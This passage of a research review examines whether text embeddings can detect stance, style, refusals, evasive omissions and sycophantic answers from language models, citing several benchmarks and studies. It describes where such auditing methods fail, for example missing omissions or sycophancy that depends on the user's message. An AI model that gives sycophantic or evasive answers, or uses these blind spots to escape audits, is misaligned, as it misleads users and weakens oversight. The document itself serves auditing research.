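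This is a hard test for the original embedder. The rewrites average 574 words and the altered copies 116, so the embedder had to rank a text about five times as long above one nearly identical to the original. Length explains part of the failure, since the original embedder did worse on longer rewrites. But even the quarter of rewrites that expanded the least scored an average of 0.12 lower than the altered copies.

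The difference in length also makes the improvement harder to interpret, because the fine-tuned embedder could have learned that long, machine-written texts are positives. Adeola checked whether longer rewrites had an advantage after training and found almost no correlation, which is somewhat reassuring. But this check only compared positives with one another. Nearly every positive was much longer than its negative, and the embedder could still have learned that difference.

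The training also had costs on other tasks:

- On texts rewritten in several styles, the share of top search results from the correct source fell from 98.8% to 88.4%.
- Classifiers trained on the embeddings to recognize entailment, contradiction or neither fell from 71% to 53% accuracy.
- The correlation between an article's similarity to its summary and expert ratings of the summary's accuracy fell from 0.21 to 0.02.

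Adeola attributes the last two drops to missing information. Every positive example in training kept all the facts, so the embedder learned to treat an omission as a difference. Experts gave one summary of a football story a perfect accuracy rating, but its similarity to the article fell from 0.91 to 0.45. Shared names caused the opposite error. Another summary named the right players but made false claims about drug use, and its similarity rose from 0.41 to 0.89.

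*Focus On Facts* is a workshop paper about one small embedder, which Adeola compared only with the same model before this training. No one checked the generated texts by hand, so some "fact-preserving" rewrites may contain errors. The experiment shows that hard negatives can change which features of a text an embedder weights most, but the embedder still failed most of the cases that its training was meant to fix.

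### Training on opposed stances

Arguments for and against the same claim are closer to the problem of sycophancy, because they share a topic but differ in attitude. In *I love pineapple on pizza != I hate pineapple on pizza* (2024), Ghafouri, Such and Suarez-Tangil trained MPNet on arguments from Kialo, a debate website where users post points for and against a claim. They used the claim as the anchor, a supporting argument as the positive and an opposing one as the negative. They tested the model on debates that were not in the training data.

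The study used KL divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical, to compare the similarity scores of agreeing and opposing pairs. The original MPNet scored 0.004, meaning that agreement had almost no effect on similarity. Training only small added modules raised the divergence to 0.44 and lowered the model's correlation with human ratings of general sentence similarity from 0.83 to 0.80. Retraining all the weights raised the divergence as high as 0.72, but the correlation fell to 0.71. Updating fewer weights seems to be a better compromise, although the model learns less about stance.

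They also searched tweets by members of the US Congress for "Abortion is healthcare." Democrats posted 76% of the matches with the original embedder and 91% after fine-tuning. However, party is only a rough stand-in for stance, and the number of matches fell from 129 to 47. They present the search as a demonstration rather than an evaluation.

Sparacino, Toni and Dejl (2026), in *Embedding Models for Stance-Aware Argument Retrieval*, found that newer embedders have the same weakness. They gave three embedders queries that combined an instruction, such as "Find evidence refuting," with a claim. With Qwen3-Embedding-8B, the strongest of the three, 39.7% of the results were about the right claim but had the wrong stance. After the researchers fine-tuned the model with opposing arguments as hard negatives, that figure fell to 2% on claims held out from training.

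The training also led to more results with the right stance but the wrong topic. On another set of arguments, their share rose from 5.6% to 12.9%, and for an older embedder, Instructor-XL, it rose from 7.5% to about 23%. The team calls this topical collapse. When every hand-picked negative example shares the topic and differs in stance, the embedder can lower its loss by relying on words such as "refuting" and giving less weight to the topic.

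Sparacino and colleagues mixed three kinds of negatives in equal parts: wrong stance, wrong topic and both wrong. They then replaced half of the wrong-stance arguments with versions in which a language model had reversed the stance but kept most of the words. Ordinary pairs of opposing arguments shared 9% of their vocabulary, while the new pairs shared 59%, so the embedder had fewer accidental differences to use.

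For Qwen on a separate evaluation set, the full mixture reduced wrong-topic results from 11.7% to 7.8% while keeping most of the improvement in stance. The smaller embedders did not show both gains. With the three-part mixture, Instructor-XL's stance errors rose from 17.5% to 31.4%, close to the 41.1% it had before any fine-tuning. The authors suggest that the smaller models lacked the capacity to track topic and stance together, but only three embedders were tested and their designs differed, so size may not be the whole explanation.

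A model that has learned to score relevance by topic can make these errors even when it reads the query and a candidate text together, rather than compressing each into a single vector. Sparacino and colleagues tested this with a reranker, a model that scores each match after reading both texts. When they reranked the original Qwen embedder's results, stance errors fell only from 39.7% to 38.5%. When they applied the same reranker to the fine-tuned embedder's results, errors rose from 2% to 35.3%.

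### From stance to behavior

These experiments trained embedders on negation, facts and stance, so they are only indirect evidence about refusals, flattery and deception. Still, they suggest a way to train an embedder on a behavior. The anchor could be a plain answer about amoxicillin, with a reworded plain answer as the positive and a sycophantic answer as the hard negative. The plain and sycophantic answers would need similar length and wording, as in a fair test of a probe.

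This would help separate flattery from plain answers to the same question, but it wouldn't bring flattering answers about colds and taxes together. In a typical batch, the loss treats texts paired with other anchors as negatives, even when they show the same behavior. Grouping flattering answers together would require positive pairs that share the behavior but differ in topic.

Topical collapse might then be useful to an auditor looking for flattery on any subject, who would want matches that share the behavior but not the topic. In a search for evidence about a claim, by contrast, an argument with the right stance on the wrong topic is an error. The collapse that Sparacino and colleagues observed was only partial, however. When they removed words from Qwen's queries one at a time, the words of the claim accounted for 75% of the total change in similarity before hard-negative training and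 still 64% afterward.

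## What tests of style, stance and implied meaning show

If topic alone identifies the positive in most training pairs, embeddings should do poorly on properties that vary within a topic. Researchers have tested this prediction on stance, style and implied meaning. The evidence is indirect because people wrote most of the test texts and almost none of the labels describe a safety-relevant behavior.

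### Seven datasets of implied meaning

Sun and colleagues supported their argument in *Position* with a pilot study of 14 embedders on seven datasets. Three datasets come from the Pragmatics Understanding Benchmark (PUB) and concern single utterances. They cover implicature (what a speaker suggests without stating it), presupposition (what a sentence assumes) and reference (who or what an expression refers to). For example, "Sam quit smoking" presupposes that Sam used to smoke. A fourth dataset, P-Stance, concerns the speaker's attitude to Donald Trump, Joe Biden or Bernie Sanders. The other three concern society and cover implicit hate speech, social bias and the political leaning of news articles.

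For most tasks, the team trained a simple classifier on labeled embeddings, as MTEB does, so the scores measure how readable a property is. For five PUB tasks, the team used no labels. They embedded each question together with its text, embedded the possible answers separately, and took the most similar answer as the embedder's prediction. This is close to searching with a description. None of the tasks involved clustering, so the study provides little evidence about whether any of these properties is dominant.

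The lexical baseline was a bag of tokens, which records only the words and word pieces in a text. The table gives accuracy in percent for the baselines and four of the embedders.

| Embedder | Mean of seven datasets | Stance | Implicit hate speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 44.8 | 51.3 | 27.5 |
| Bag of tokens | 62.2 | 73.4 | 59.6 |
| S-BERT (a small model, all-MiniLM-L6-v2) | 64.8 | 72.9 | 60.8 |
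| Stella | 69.8 | 76.5 | 60.4 |
| OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large | 75.0 | 83.7 | 67.1 |
| GTE-Qwen | 75.2 | 80.9 | 65.6 |

The paper's abstract calls the gains of "even state-of-the-art embeddings" over lexical baselines marginal. That is fair for S-BERT, which beats the bag of tokens by 2.6 points on average and does worse on stance. It is hard to justify for Stella, the best of the eight BERT-style encoders, which gains 7.6 points. It doesn't fit GTE-Qwen or OpenAI's large model, where a gain of 13 points cuts the error rate from 37.8% to 24.8%, or by about a third. The paper's results discussion applies "marginal" only to the BERT-style encoders, but its introduction and conclusion repeat the broader claim.

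"Marginal" fits more of the models on implicit hate speech, where none of the 14 gained more than 7.5 points over the bag of tokens on average across three tasks. OpenAI's large model beat the bag of tokens by 12 points at sorting hateful texts by type, but by less than 6 at telling hateful texts from others and by about 4 at identifying the target.

The study can't explain why some embedders do better, because size, pretraining and vector length all vary together. The three embedders built from language models have about 7 billion parameters, while the BERT-style encoders have at most 435 million. The study also used default settings without writing instructions for each task, which may understate what some of the models can do.

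Sun and colleagues rely more on a comparison with MTEB's classification tasks, where the same embedders outperform a bag of tokens by much more. But the size of the gain also depends on how well the bag of tokens does. It reaches 80.7% on the social bias dataset, which leaves less room for improvement than on a task where it does badly.

The stance result comes closest to the kind of fair test described earlier. Each politician has a separate task, so a classifier can't succeed by distinguishing texts about Trump from texts about Biden. A classifier using word counts still scores 73.4%, presumably because supporters and opponents use different slogans. One using OpenAI's embeddings makes about 39% fewer errors, which is good evidence that the embeddings capture stance beyond word choice. The result doesn't show whether a classifier trained on support for Biden would recognize support for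 someone else.

### When shared words point to the wrong answer

In one group of PUB tasks that rely on similarity alone, the embedder has to match a figurative expression to its meaning. Linq-Mistral, the strongest embedder on PUB, chose correctly 88.6% of the time without a hint and 94.5% with a helpful one. With a contrastive hint, its accuracy was 61.4%, 27 points lower than with no hint. The bag of tokens did worse in all three conditions, scoring 50.4% without a hint, 74.7% with a helpful one, and 32.7% with a contrastive one, which is well below guessing. The contrastive hint probably lowered accuracy because it shares words with the wrong answer, which puts wording in conflict with meaning.

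Classifiers trained to detect sarcasm gave similar results. Guessing would score about 51%, but the bag of tokens scored 12.5% and S-BERT 34%. A classifier that does so much worse than guessing has probably learned cues that indicate the opposite label in the test texts. E5-Mistral scored highest, at 69%. That is more than 56 points above the bag of tokens, but it still misclassified almost a third of the texts, so a large gain over word counts doesn't guarantee a useful detector.

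On some tasks, nearly all the detectable signal is in which words appear. On a task about whether one sentence implicates another, a bag-of-tokens model scored 86% and OpenAI's large embedding model scored 83.1%.

### A benchmark for style

MTEB has no tasks designed to test style. *STEB* (Rivera Soto, Wegmann and Aggazzotti, 2026) introduces a style benchmark of 96 datasets in seven languages and evaluates 40 models on it. The main scores use only the English data.

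STEB's five kinds of task cover two of the three senses of "capture." Clustering, judging from similarity whether two texts share a label, and finding other texts by the same author all depend on distances between embeddings, so they measure whether style is dominant. Probing measures whether style is readable. A classifier predicts 46 simple features, such as the number of adjectives or syllables. Each feature is divided into five equally common ranges, so guessing scores 20%. The paper's main text describes a linear probe, but an appendix describes a small neural network, which could pick up properties a linear probe would miss. The fifth task, order alignment, is explained below.

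| Model | Overall | Clustering | Author search | Probing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 34.7 | 2.7 | 35.2 | 43.0 |
| MPNet (all-mpnet-base-v2) | 40.3 | 8.5 | 49.0 | 45.6 |
| N-grams | 41.5 | 6.8 | 51.0 | 55.7 |
| LUAR-CRUD | 50.8 | 19.7 | 77.6 | 53.8 |

All scores are out of 100. Clustering uses V-measure, and author search uses the average of one divided by the rank of the first correct result. LUAR-CRUD is a style embedder from 2021, trained to give texts by the same author similar vectors. The n-gram baseline counts short character strings, single tokens, token pairs and parts of speech, and gives rarer ones more weight. It uses no neural network.

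MPNet and several other general-purpose embedders do slightly worse overall than n-gram counts. MPNet's probing score is more than twice chance, but its clusters hardly match the style labels. Style can therefore be partly recovered from these embeddings, but it is far from their dominant feature. Part of the failure is due to the difficulty of clustering by style, since even LUAR-CRUD reaches a V-measure of only about 20, and the best of the 40 models reaches about 26.

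Qwen3-Embedding-8B's score calls for more caution than the comparison between MPNet and n-grams. Rivera Soto and colleagues highlight the score because the model ranks near the top of MTEB, but the model also did badly where topic should have helped. One set of tasks involves judging whether two neighboring passages have the same author, and in the easy version, a change of author usually brings a change of topic. The other eight general-purpose embedders scored an AUC of 0.87 to 0.89 on the easy version. Qwen3-Embedding-8B scored 0.63, about the same as Qwen language models with no embedding training. A model that is excellent at searching by topic should do well on this version, so the benchmark may not have run it in a way that suits it.

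On the easy version of the same task, the general-purpose embedder MPNet scored 0.87, as did LUAR-CRUD, which is specialized for recognizing authors. They differed on the hard version, which keeps the topic constant. LUAR-CRUD scored 0.61 and MPNet 0.44. A score below 0.5 means that embeddings of passages by different authors tend to be slightly more similar than embeddings of passages by the same author.

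Order alignment controls for topic more directly. Suppose the reference texts are "gonna take amoxicillin lol" and "I intend to take amoxicillin." The model has to put "The train is delayed" and "ugh train's late again" in the same order, with the casual text first. A harder variant adds a distractor that shares the reference texts' topic but not their styles, such as "Amoxicillin, 20 capsules, store below 25 degrees." An embedder that mainly responds to topic will choose the distractor.

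STEB reports scores on this variant as a test of independence from content, and eight of the nine general-purpose embedders were right only 5.1% to 5.5% of the time. Qwen3-Embedding-8B reached 24%, but so did language models with no embedding training, perhaps because a distractor has less effect on vectors that carry little topic information. The style embedder StyleDistance reached 44%, but its training data overlapped with two of the eleven datasets. Without those two, its lead over CISR, another style embedder, shrinks from 12 points to about 2.

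Rivera Soto led the work on LUAR and Wegmann led the work on CISR, so the benchmark's creators are comparing their own models with others. That is a reason to replicate the results, but it wouldn't explain why MPNet scores below chance when the topic stays the same.

### Wording, register and an author's habits

Two common criticisms of embeddings are that they follow the surface of a text instead of its meaning, and that they miss style, which is also on the surface. Both can be true because "surface" can refer to shared wording, to register (the variety of language that suits a situation, such as a chat with a friend or a letter to a court), or to an author's habits (the choices that persist when the subject and the situation change).

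Take the invented sentence "honestly, amoxicillin won't help that cold..." as a starting point.

| What the other text shares | Invented example |
|---|---|
| Wording | "Amoxicillin will help that cold." |
| Register | "nah, you can skip the tax form" |
| An author's habits | "honestly, the refund takes ages..." |

General-purpose embedders respond strongly to shared wording, especially to words that indicate the topic. This is why near-copies with one changed fact scored as more similar to the original than faithful rewrites did in Adeola's test. Writing habits show up in punctuation, contractions and small words such as "honestly," which carry little information about the topic. An embedder can therefore place the first example close to the original and the last one far away.

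STEB's results by type of style fit this explanation. On register (formality, simplicity and politeness), MPNet, a general-purpose embedder, scored 37.6 and StyleDistance 40.0. On authors' habits, MPNet scored 57.5 and LUAR-CRUD 77.0. On dialect, MPNet scored 23.3 and StyleDistance 56.9. Each group mixes several measures, so only comparisons within a group mean much, but general-purpose embedders are clearly much further behind on habits and dialect than on register.

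The n-gram baseline shows the same split. It gets only 5.6% of the distractor items right because its counts are full of topic words. But it also counts punctuation and parts of speech, which a probe can pick out while ignoring the rest. This helps explain why it beats MPNet by 10 points at probing.

Contrastive training on meaning may weaken or hide some of the stylistic information in the underlying models. BERT, RoBERTa and related models that learned only to fill in missing words all scored higher on STEB than every general-purpose embedder. On probing, the smaller version of RoBERTa scored 61.3, while the best general-purpose embedder scored 52.1. A firmer test would compare the same model before and after contrastive training.

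Ostheimer, Kloft and Fellenz (2025), in *Challenging Assumptions in Learning Generic Text Style Embeddings*, found that register was easy to detect in BERT's representations before any training on style. A linear probe on BERT's first-token state distinguished formal from informal sentences with 88.4% accuracy, and Shakespearean from modern English with 85.7%. They didn't compare the probe with a classifier based on word counts, and the word "thou" alone must identify many of the Shakespearean lines.

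They then tried to improve BERT with contrastive training on many small changes, such as shifting a sentence to the future tense, hoping it would learn about style in general. This didn't help, and accuracy on formality fell to between 78% and 86%, depending on how they sampled the sentences. They suggest that the loss may have pushed different styles too far apart, and that contrasting sentences with different content may have made it harder to learn what distinguishes styles.

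The more successful style embedders control the content of their training pairs. StyleDistance uses synthetic examples in which style varies separately from topic. CISR uses positive pairs written by the same author on different topics. The training proposed earlier for flattery is similar, but its positive pairs share a behavior instead of an author. CISR had the best AUC of all 40 models on the hard version of the authorship task, a modest but encouraging 0.66.

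A specialized embedder can also beat a language model that reads the texts. Rivera Soto and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 a set of product reviews by one author and asked it to rank 100 candidate sets by how likely the same person was to have written them. GPT-5.2 ranked the right set first in 59% of cases, while the embedder LUAR-CRUD did so in 83% with a tiny fraction of the computation. The prompt contained all the candidates at once, which is demanding for a language model, and newer models may do better. Still, a language-model judge may miss information in a text that another method can detect.

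### Reading wellbeing from embeddings

An earlier result makes general-purpose embeddings look more capable. *Uncovering Latent Human Wellbeing in LLM Embeddings* (Freire, Tan and Emmons, 2023, with the research organization FAR AI) tested whether embeddings reflect how pleasant a situation is. It used pairs of short scenarios from the ETHICS dataset, where people had judged which scenario in each pair was more pleasant. In one pair, someone buys either a toothbrush with soft bristles or one whose bristles hurt their gums.

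In the more successful version of the method, the team compared the scenarios before looking for patterns:

1. They placed the scenarios in a prompt, such as one stating that the first is more pleasant than the second, and embedded it.
2. They swapped the scenarios, embedded the prompt again and subtracted one vector from the other. For prompts with room for only one scenario, they subtracted the two scenarios' embeddings.
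3. They ran PCA on the differences from all the training pairs and kept only the direction of greatest variation.
4. They used labels to decide which end of that direction meant "more pleasant."

With OpenAI's text-embedding-ada-002, this single direction identified the more pleasant scenario in 73.7% of test pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. A BERT model trained on the full set of labels reached 74.6%. When the team ran PCA on individual scenarios instead of differences, the best accuracy was 68.4%.

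PCA found the direction without labels, so pleasantness was close to being a dominant property here. The test's design contributed a lot to this, because both scenarios in a pair tend to share a setting, and subtraction removes what they share. In the earlier worked example, subtracting the answer about colds from the refusal about colds gives (1, 0.2) − (1, −0.2) = (0, 0.4), which removes the topic and leaves only the behavior. An auditor might be able to do something similar by sampling two answers to every prompt and analyzing the differences between their embeddings.

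The first direction that PCA finds will match the behavior only if the behavior is the main difference between the answers. Two answers to a medical question may differ more in length than in flattery, and then PCA will find length first. In 2023 experiments by Farquhar and colleagues, adding an irrelevant word to half the prompts changed what unsupervised methods found.

Freire and colleagues also reported the best result from many combinations of 14 models and seven prompts, and the prompt that suited one model often didn't suit another. They gave no lexical baseline, although words like "hurt" are good clues to how pleasant a situation is. Their result shows that a simple evaluative property can be prominent in an embedding. It is less clear whether flattery would be as prominent, since a sycophantic answer and a deserved compliment can use the same cheerful words.

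### Agreement, intent and machine-written text

Of the PUB tasks, agreement detection is the closest to sycophancy. It tests whether the similarity of two texts' embeddings shows that the texts agree. Guessing scores 50%, the bag of tokens 51% and the BERT-style encoders between 53.5% and 60%. Linq-Mistral has the highest score, 70%. The stance results are better, but each classifier in those tests learned to detect stances toward only one named politician. In a sycophancy audit, the target changes with every user, and an embedding of the answer alone leaves out what the user believes. Even a perfect agreement detector couldn't distinguish sycophancy from agreement with a user who is right.

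The label closest to deception is in the social bias dataset, where one task is to predict whether the writer intended to offend. OpenAI's large model scored 82.3% on this task, compared with 76.1% for the bag of tokens. These scores don't show that embeddings can reveal a writer's actual intent, because the labels record how readers interpreted the text. Those interpretations depend on cues in the text, and a lie may contain no such cues.

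STEB includes tasks that cluster texts by whether a person or a particular language model wrote them. The results are the most direct evidence here about model outputs, though they concern authorship, not behavior. MPNet scored a V-measure of 6.3, the n-gram baseline scored 12.8, and LUAR-CRUD scored 25.2. DeBERTa, a language model without embedding training, scored 36.0.

On three further datasets, where the texts or prompts had been altered to evade detection, MPNet scored 0.04 and DeBERTa scored 100, the maximum. These datasets were meant to be harder, so DeBERTa's perfect score suggests that the texts contain some simple giveaway, such as their formatting, that MPNet's clusters did not capture.

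Auditing a single model is easier than these tests in one way, because differences between authors no longer obscure differences in behavior. Even so, a style embedder may be a poor choice for finding unusual outputs if researchers produce the deceptive examples by having the model play a flat-earther, as von Klinski and colleagues did. The embedder could separate those examples by the character's way of talking and miss the same lie in the model's ordinary voice.

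## Refusals and evasive answers

A plain refusal should be the easiest safety-relevant behavior to detect in an embedding, because the model usually states it outright, in words like "I can't help with that" that don't depend on the topic. *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) used a keyword filter built from the responses that each model repeated most often and that researchers had confirmed by hand were refusals. The filter labeled about 72% of all responses as full refusals. Evasive answers are harder to detect because they don't have to contain any such phrase.

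### Recognizing a refusal and predicting one

Reuter and Schulze (2023), in *I'm Afraid I Can't Do That*, labeled 1,706 ChatGPT responses by hand as compliance or refusal and trained classifiers to tell them apart. A BERT classifier was right 96.5% of the time, and a logistic regression that used only the frequencies of words and short phrases was right 90.6% of the time, compared with 62% for always guessing "compliance." The words and phrases that best indicated a refusal included "cannot," "sorry" and "AI language model."

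BERT made about 63% fewer errors than the word-count classifier, but Reuter and Schulze trained BERT for this task, so a general-purpose embedding might not do as well. Their data also made the task easier. About 41% of the prompts came from eight templates about American political figures, and six of those templates asked for a poem. ChatGPT usually wrote a poem when it complied and prose when it refused, so a classifier could get many of these right by recognizing verse.

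Reuter and Schulze also tried to predict refusals from the prompt alone. On 985 questions from Quora, BERT predicted 75.9% correctly and the word-count model 73.9%. ChatGPT had complied with roughly 69% of these questions, so neither model did much better than always guessing "compliance." The best predictors of refusal were mostly topics and insults, such as "trump," "muslims" and "stupid."

An analyst who embeds each prompt together with its response can confuse recognizing a refusal with predicting one from the prompt's subject. A probe on the combined vector could score well above chance by learning only which subjects ChatGPT avoids.

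### Reasons for refusing

In *Cannot or Should Not?*, von Recum, Schnabl and colleagues (2024) tested whether embeddings reveal why a model refused. They divided refusals into 16 categories across two branches. In "cannot" refusals, the model lacks something it needs, such as a skill, information or the ability to draw. In "should not" refusals, the obstacle is a rule or a risk, such as the law, someone's privacy or a ban on explicit content.

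One research team collected 8,650 real examples, and a human annotator checked the category GPT-4o suggested for each. Four people then independently labeled 501 of them. All four agreed on a single category in only 27% of cases, partly because the team had deliberately picked unusual refusals.

The team trained two classifiers on synthetic refusals and tested them on these 501 examples. A BERT classifier matched the majority label 37% of the time, and a logistic regression on fixed embeddings from NV-Embed-v2, a general-purpose embedder, matched it 52.5% of the time. Guessing would have scored about 8%. Mistral Large, the best of the language models they prompted to do the same job, scored 52.1%. At 2024 prices, the embedding method cost about half a cent per thousand refusals, compared with about $10 for GPT-4o.

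The logistic regression is a linear probe, so the reason for a refusal is at least partly readable from the embedding. The probe did well when the model had asked for missing context or explained that it has no personal opinions, but it often confused "information hazards" (refusals to share dangerous information) with refusals based on legal grounds or explicit content. The human annotators also tended to give information hazards more than one label.

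Some of these errors are unavoidable because the probe used embeddings of the outputs without the requests. A refusal such as "Sorry, I can't help with that" includes no reason, so the annotators had to infer one from the request.

Von Recum and colleagues removed outputs that weren't refusals from the test, so their results don't show how well embeddings separate refusals from answers. They also didn't compare the probe with word counts, which might have done well, since a refusal on legal grounds is likely to contain "illegal." When Reuter and Schulze separated refusals from answers, word counts alone reached about 90%, so embeddings could add at most about 10 points on data like theirs.

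### One group or many?

Li, Chen and Saphra (2024) come closest to a direct clustering result in *ChatGPT Doesn't Trust Chargers Fans*. They sent GPT-3.5 the same sensitive requests from many invented users, each introduced with a short biography. They kept only requests that the model sometimes refused and sometimes answered, such as "How do people cheat on tests?" For one request, they embedded all the responses with GTE-large-v1.5, a general-purpose embedder, and plotted them in two dimensions using PCA.

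The refusals and the full answers formed separate clusters that closely matched GPT-4o's labels. PCA doesn't use labels, so refusal appears to be a dominant property of these embeddings when the request stays the same. Some of the refusals contained no stock phrase. The evidence is a plot for a selected request, with no clustering score and no control for length.

Refusals of different requests may not form a single group. *LLM2Vec-Gen* (2026) describes an embedder that represents a query by the response a language model would give to it. For a harmful query, the vector therefore represents a refusal. According to the paper, these vectors remain specific to the query. In one example, the response declines to help with a video about fraud but also mentions identity theft, so the vector can still capture the subject.

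The researchers also measured how readily harmful queries retrieve harmful passages. With the 8-billion-parameter Qwen 3, the score was 54.2 for ordinary query embeddings and 45.0 for the new ones. If the new vectors had contained only the refusal, the score would probably have fallen much further. However, the vectors only approximate the embedding of a response, and the model may not have refused every query.

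Von Recum and colleagues mention several clusters of very similar refusals in their data, along with many outliers. They had collected the refusals by averaging the embeddings of some known refusals, searching for similar examples and having a language model check the candidates. Averaging works best if refusals lie close together. If they form separate groups by topic, the average may fall between the groups, and a search around it could miss refusals on unusual subjects.

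How much refusals split by topic probably depends on the model. Bare refusals like "I can't help with that" should form a tight cluster whatever the request, while a refusal that explains the dangers of explosives should end up closer to other texts about explosives. For *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), Li, Wang and colleagues sent 200 harmful prompts to each of 16 models and had GPT-5.5 label the responses. GPT-4o gave no reason in 92% of its refusals. Claude Opus 4.6, a newer model, justified 92% of its refusals by calling the request harmful, improper or illegal. The team didn't embed the responses, but GPT-4o's refusals would be more likely than Claude Opus 4.6's to fall into a single k-means cluster.

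An auditor can avoid this problem by clustering the responses to one prompt at a time, as in the GPT-3.5 plot. This requires many responses to each prompt, which is easy to arrange in an experiment but rare in ordinary user conversations.

### Do phrase lists still work?

OpenAI and Anthropic models released in early 2024 apologized in more than 90% of their refusals, according to Li, Wang and colleagues. By early 2026, the rate had fallen to 0–4%. A detector that searches for "sorry" would miss nearly all of the newer models' refusals.

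Across the 16 models, 90% of refusals explicitly declined the request, and the judge found no hedging in any of them, so newer refusals aren't necessarily softer. An updated list with phrases such as "I can't" and "I won't" should still catch most of them.

The text after a refusal may be a bigger problem for embeddings. In 39% of refusals, the model then offered something safer, such as general information or a list of resources. In those cases, pooling may dilute the sentence that declines the request.

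Phrase lists can flag answers that aren't refusals and miss ones that are. *sudoLLM* (2025) gives the example of "I am sorry to hear about the discomfort you are feeling", which string matching would flag as a refusal, though it can introduce good advice in a medical conversation. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026), a study of cybersecurity requests, compared a list of refusal patterns with human labels on 200 responses. The two agreed 80% of the time, and the list flagged more refusals than people did.

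*Evaluating Chinese Large Language Models* (2025) compared a set of rules with a BERT classifier trained to detect refusals. The rules found refusals in 24.5% of responses, and the classifier found them in 29.5%. When people checked 100 responses on which the two methods disagreed, 98 were refusals.

Classifiers trained on refusals generally detect them better than phrase matching does. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a test on XSTest, a set of unsafe requests and harmless ones that resemble them. WildGuard, a ready-made safety classifier, agreed with human labels on 96.3% of responses, compared with 90.0% for phrase matching. These figures exclude responses on which the three annotators disagreed, so they probably overstate how well both methods handle difficult cases. *Measuring What Matters* (2025) cautions that classifiers trained on generic data may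 also miss the way a particular application refuses.

Errors in a phrase list can distort comparisons between users. Li, Chen and Saphra found that GPT-3.5 gave invented users aged 13 to 17 the fewest stock refusals and more often changed the subject instead. An auditor who counted only stock phrases would underestimate how often the model refused these users.

One compromise is to match refusal phrases in the clear cases and use a language-model judge for the rest. *Do LLMs Follow Their Own Rules?* (2026) counts a short response with a refusal phrase as a refusal and sends longer responses that contain one to a judge. It counts any long response that lacks a refusal phrase as compliance, even an evasive one, without sending it to the judge.

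### Partial answers, narrower answers and quoted refusals

Suppose a user asks, "What are the common side effects of amoxicillin, and can I take it with methotrexate?" Amoxicillin can raise methotrexate, an arthritis drug, to dangerous levels in the blood. The table gives invented outputs for four difficult cases. All of them respond to this question except the third, which responds to a request for a short scene in a pharmacy.

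| Case | Invented output |
|---|---|
| Partial compliance | "Nausea, diarrhea and rashes are common. I can't advise you on methotrexate." |
| Safe answer to a narrower question | "Amoxicillin is safe for most adults who aren't allergic to penicillin." |
| Refusal inside a story | "'I'm sorry, but I can't sell you amoxicillin,' said the pharmacist, and Tom went home." |
| Omission | "Nausea, diarrhea and rashes are common. Swallow the capsules with water and space the doses evenly." |

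Partial compliance is a difficult case, partly because researchers label it differently. Reuter and Schulze counted a response as a refusal if ChatGPT disavowed an answer and then gave it anyway. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) counts a disclaimer followed by the requested content as compliance. A probe could score well under one rule and badly under the other on the same embeddings.

Other borderline responses cause similar disagreements. Von Recum and colleagues count a response as a refusal when it corrects a false premise, as in "There is no Pope of Maxvorstadt." The annotators for *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* were divided on such corrections, on requests for clarification, and on responses that state a limitation and then give partial help.

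The position of the refusal can also matter. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) presents a way to preserve refusals when a model's words are sampled more randomly. The method detects refusals by their opening words, so it misses a response that offers help with creative writing and then declines to write fake reviews. Such responses account for only about 5% of the refusals it fails to preserve. An embedding of the full response would at least cover the later refusal.

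A safe answer to a narrower question may contain no refusal phrase. In a third of the responses that Reuter and Schulze counted as refusals, ChatGPT answered a related but more acceptable question. Li, Wang and colleagues classified only 10% of refusals as implicit, but the two studies used different prompts and definitions, so the figures don't show a trend. Embeddings may distinguish a narrower answer from full answers to the same request if their subjects differ enough. In the table's example, both answers would be about the safety of amoxicillin, so the difference could be small.

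The pharmacy scene contains a textbook refusal, but the model did exactly what the user asked. A phrase list would mistakenly flag it as a refusal, and so might a probe trained only on refusals and factual answers. Adding stories with quoted refusals to the training data, labeled as compliance, would train the probe to distinguish them from actual refusals.

### What omission leaves out

In the last example, the user asked whether two drugs are safe together, and the output never mentions the second drug. None of its wording is evasive, and it would be a complete answer for someone who had asked only about side effects and how to take the capsules.

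The output's embedding is therefore the same in both cases. If half the users who get this text had asked about methotrexate and half had not, a classifier that uses only the embedding will be wrong for half of them. More labels or a better embedder can't fix this, because the missing information is in the request.

Comparing the output with a complete answer would help in principle, but the difference may be tiny. Suppose a complete answer has 400 tokens, and 20 of them warn about methotrexate. As a simplification, let the other 380 tokens have an average vector a and the warning an average vector b, both of length 1 and at right angles to each other. With mean pooling, the complete answer has the embedding 0.95a + 0.05b. If the evasive answer has the embedding a, their cosine similarity is

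0.95 / √(0.95² + 0.05²) ≈ 0.999

Ordinary differences in wording could easily change the similarity by more than this.

Training can make an embedder more sensitive to missing facts, as Adeola's fine-tuning did. But such an embedder would also react when an answer left out advice on storing the capsules, even though the user didn't ask for it.

Datasets of refusals offer little help with omission. Von Recum and colleagues exclude answers that fail to do what the user asked without explicitly declining, because they count these as model failures rather than refusals. Li, Wang and colleagues do categorize partial answers, which made up 4% of responses, but all of their prompts were harmful requests. An evasive answer to an ordinary medical question wouldn't appear in either dataset.

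A language-model judge can compare the output with the request. In the validation by Li, Wang and colleagues, GPT-5.5 agreed with the human labels of full, partial or no compliance on 95 of 100 responses. But 77 of those were refusals, so the result is weak evidence of how often the judge would notice a missing answer about methotrexate.

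## Sycophantic answers

A user describes a plan and asks a model to assess it, and the model replies, "Yes, your plan is sound." If the plan is to see a doctor about a cough that has lasted two months, the reply is good advice. If the plan is to treat the cough with leftover amoxicillin, the reply is probably sycophantic. An embedder given only the reply returns the same vector in both cases.

### One vector, two correct labels

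The argument against embedding answers alone has three premises:

1. Whether an answer is sycophantic can depend on what the user said.
2. An embedding of the answer alone contains nothing about the user's message beyond what the answer repeats or implies.
3. Some answers appear both in conversations where they are sycophantic and in conversations where they are not.

If all three hold, any classifier that uses only the answer's embedding must mislabel some answers, however many examples it learns from.

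Recent definitions support the first premise. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (Li, Barry and colleagues, 2026) counts an answer as sycophantic only if the user gives a cue in the prompt (such as a belief or preference), the answer shifts toward it, and the shift makes the answer less truthful or less careful. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) records whether each user's claim was valid, so that its grader does not penalize agreement with a user who was right.

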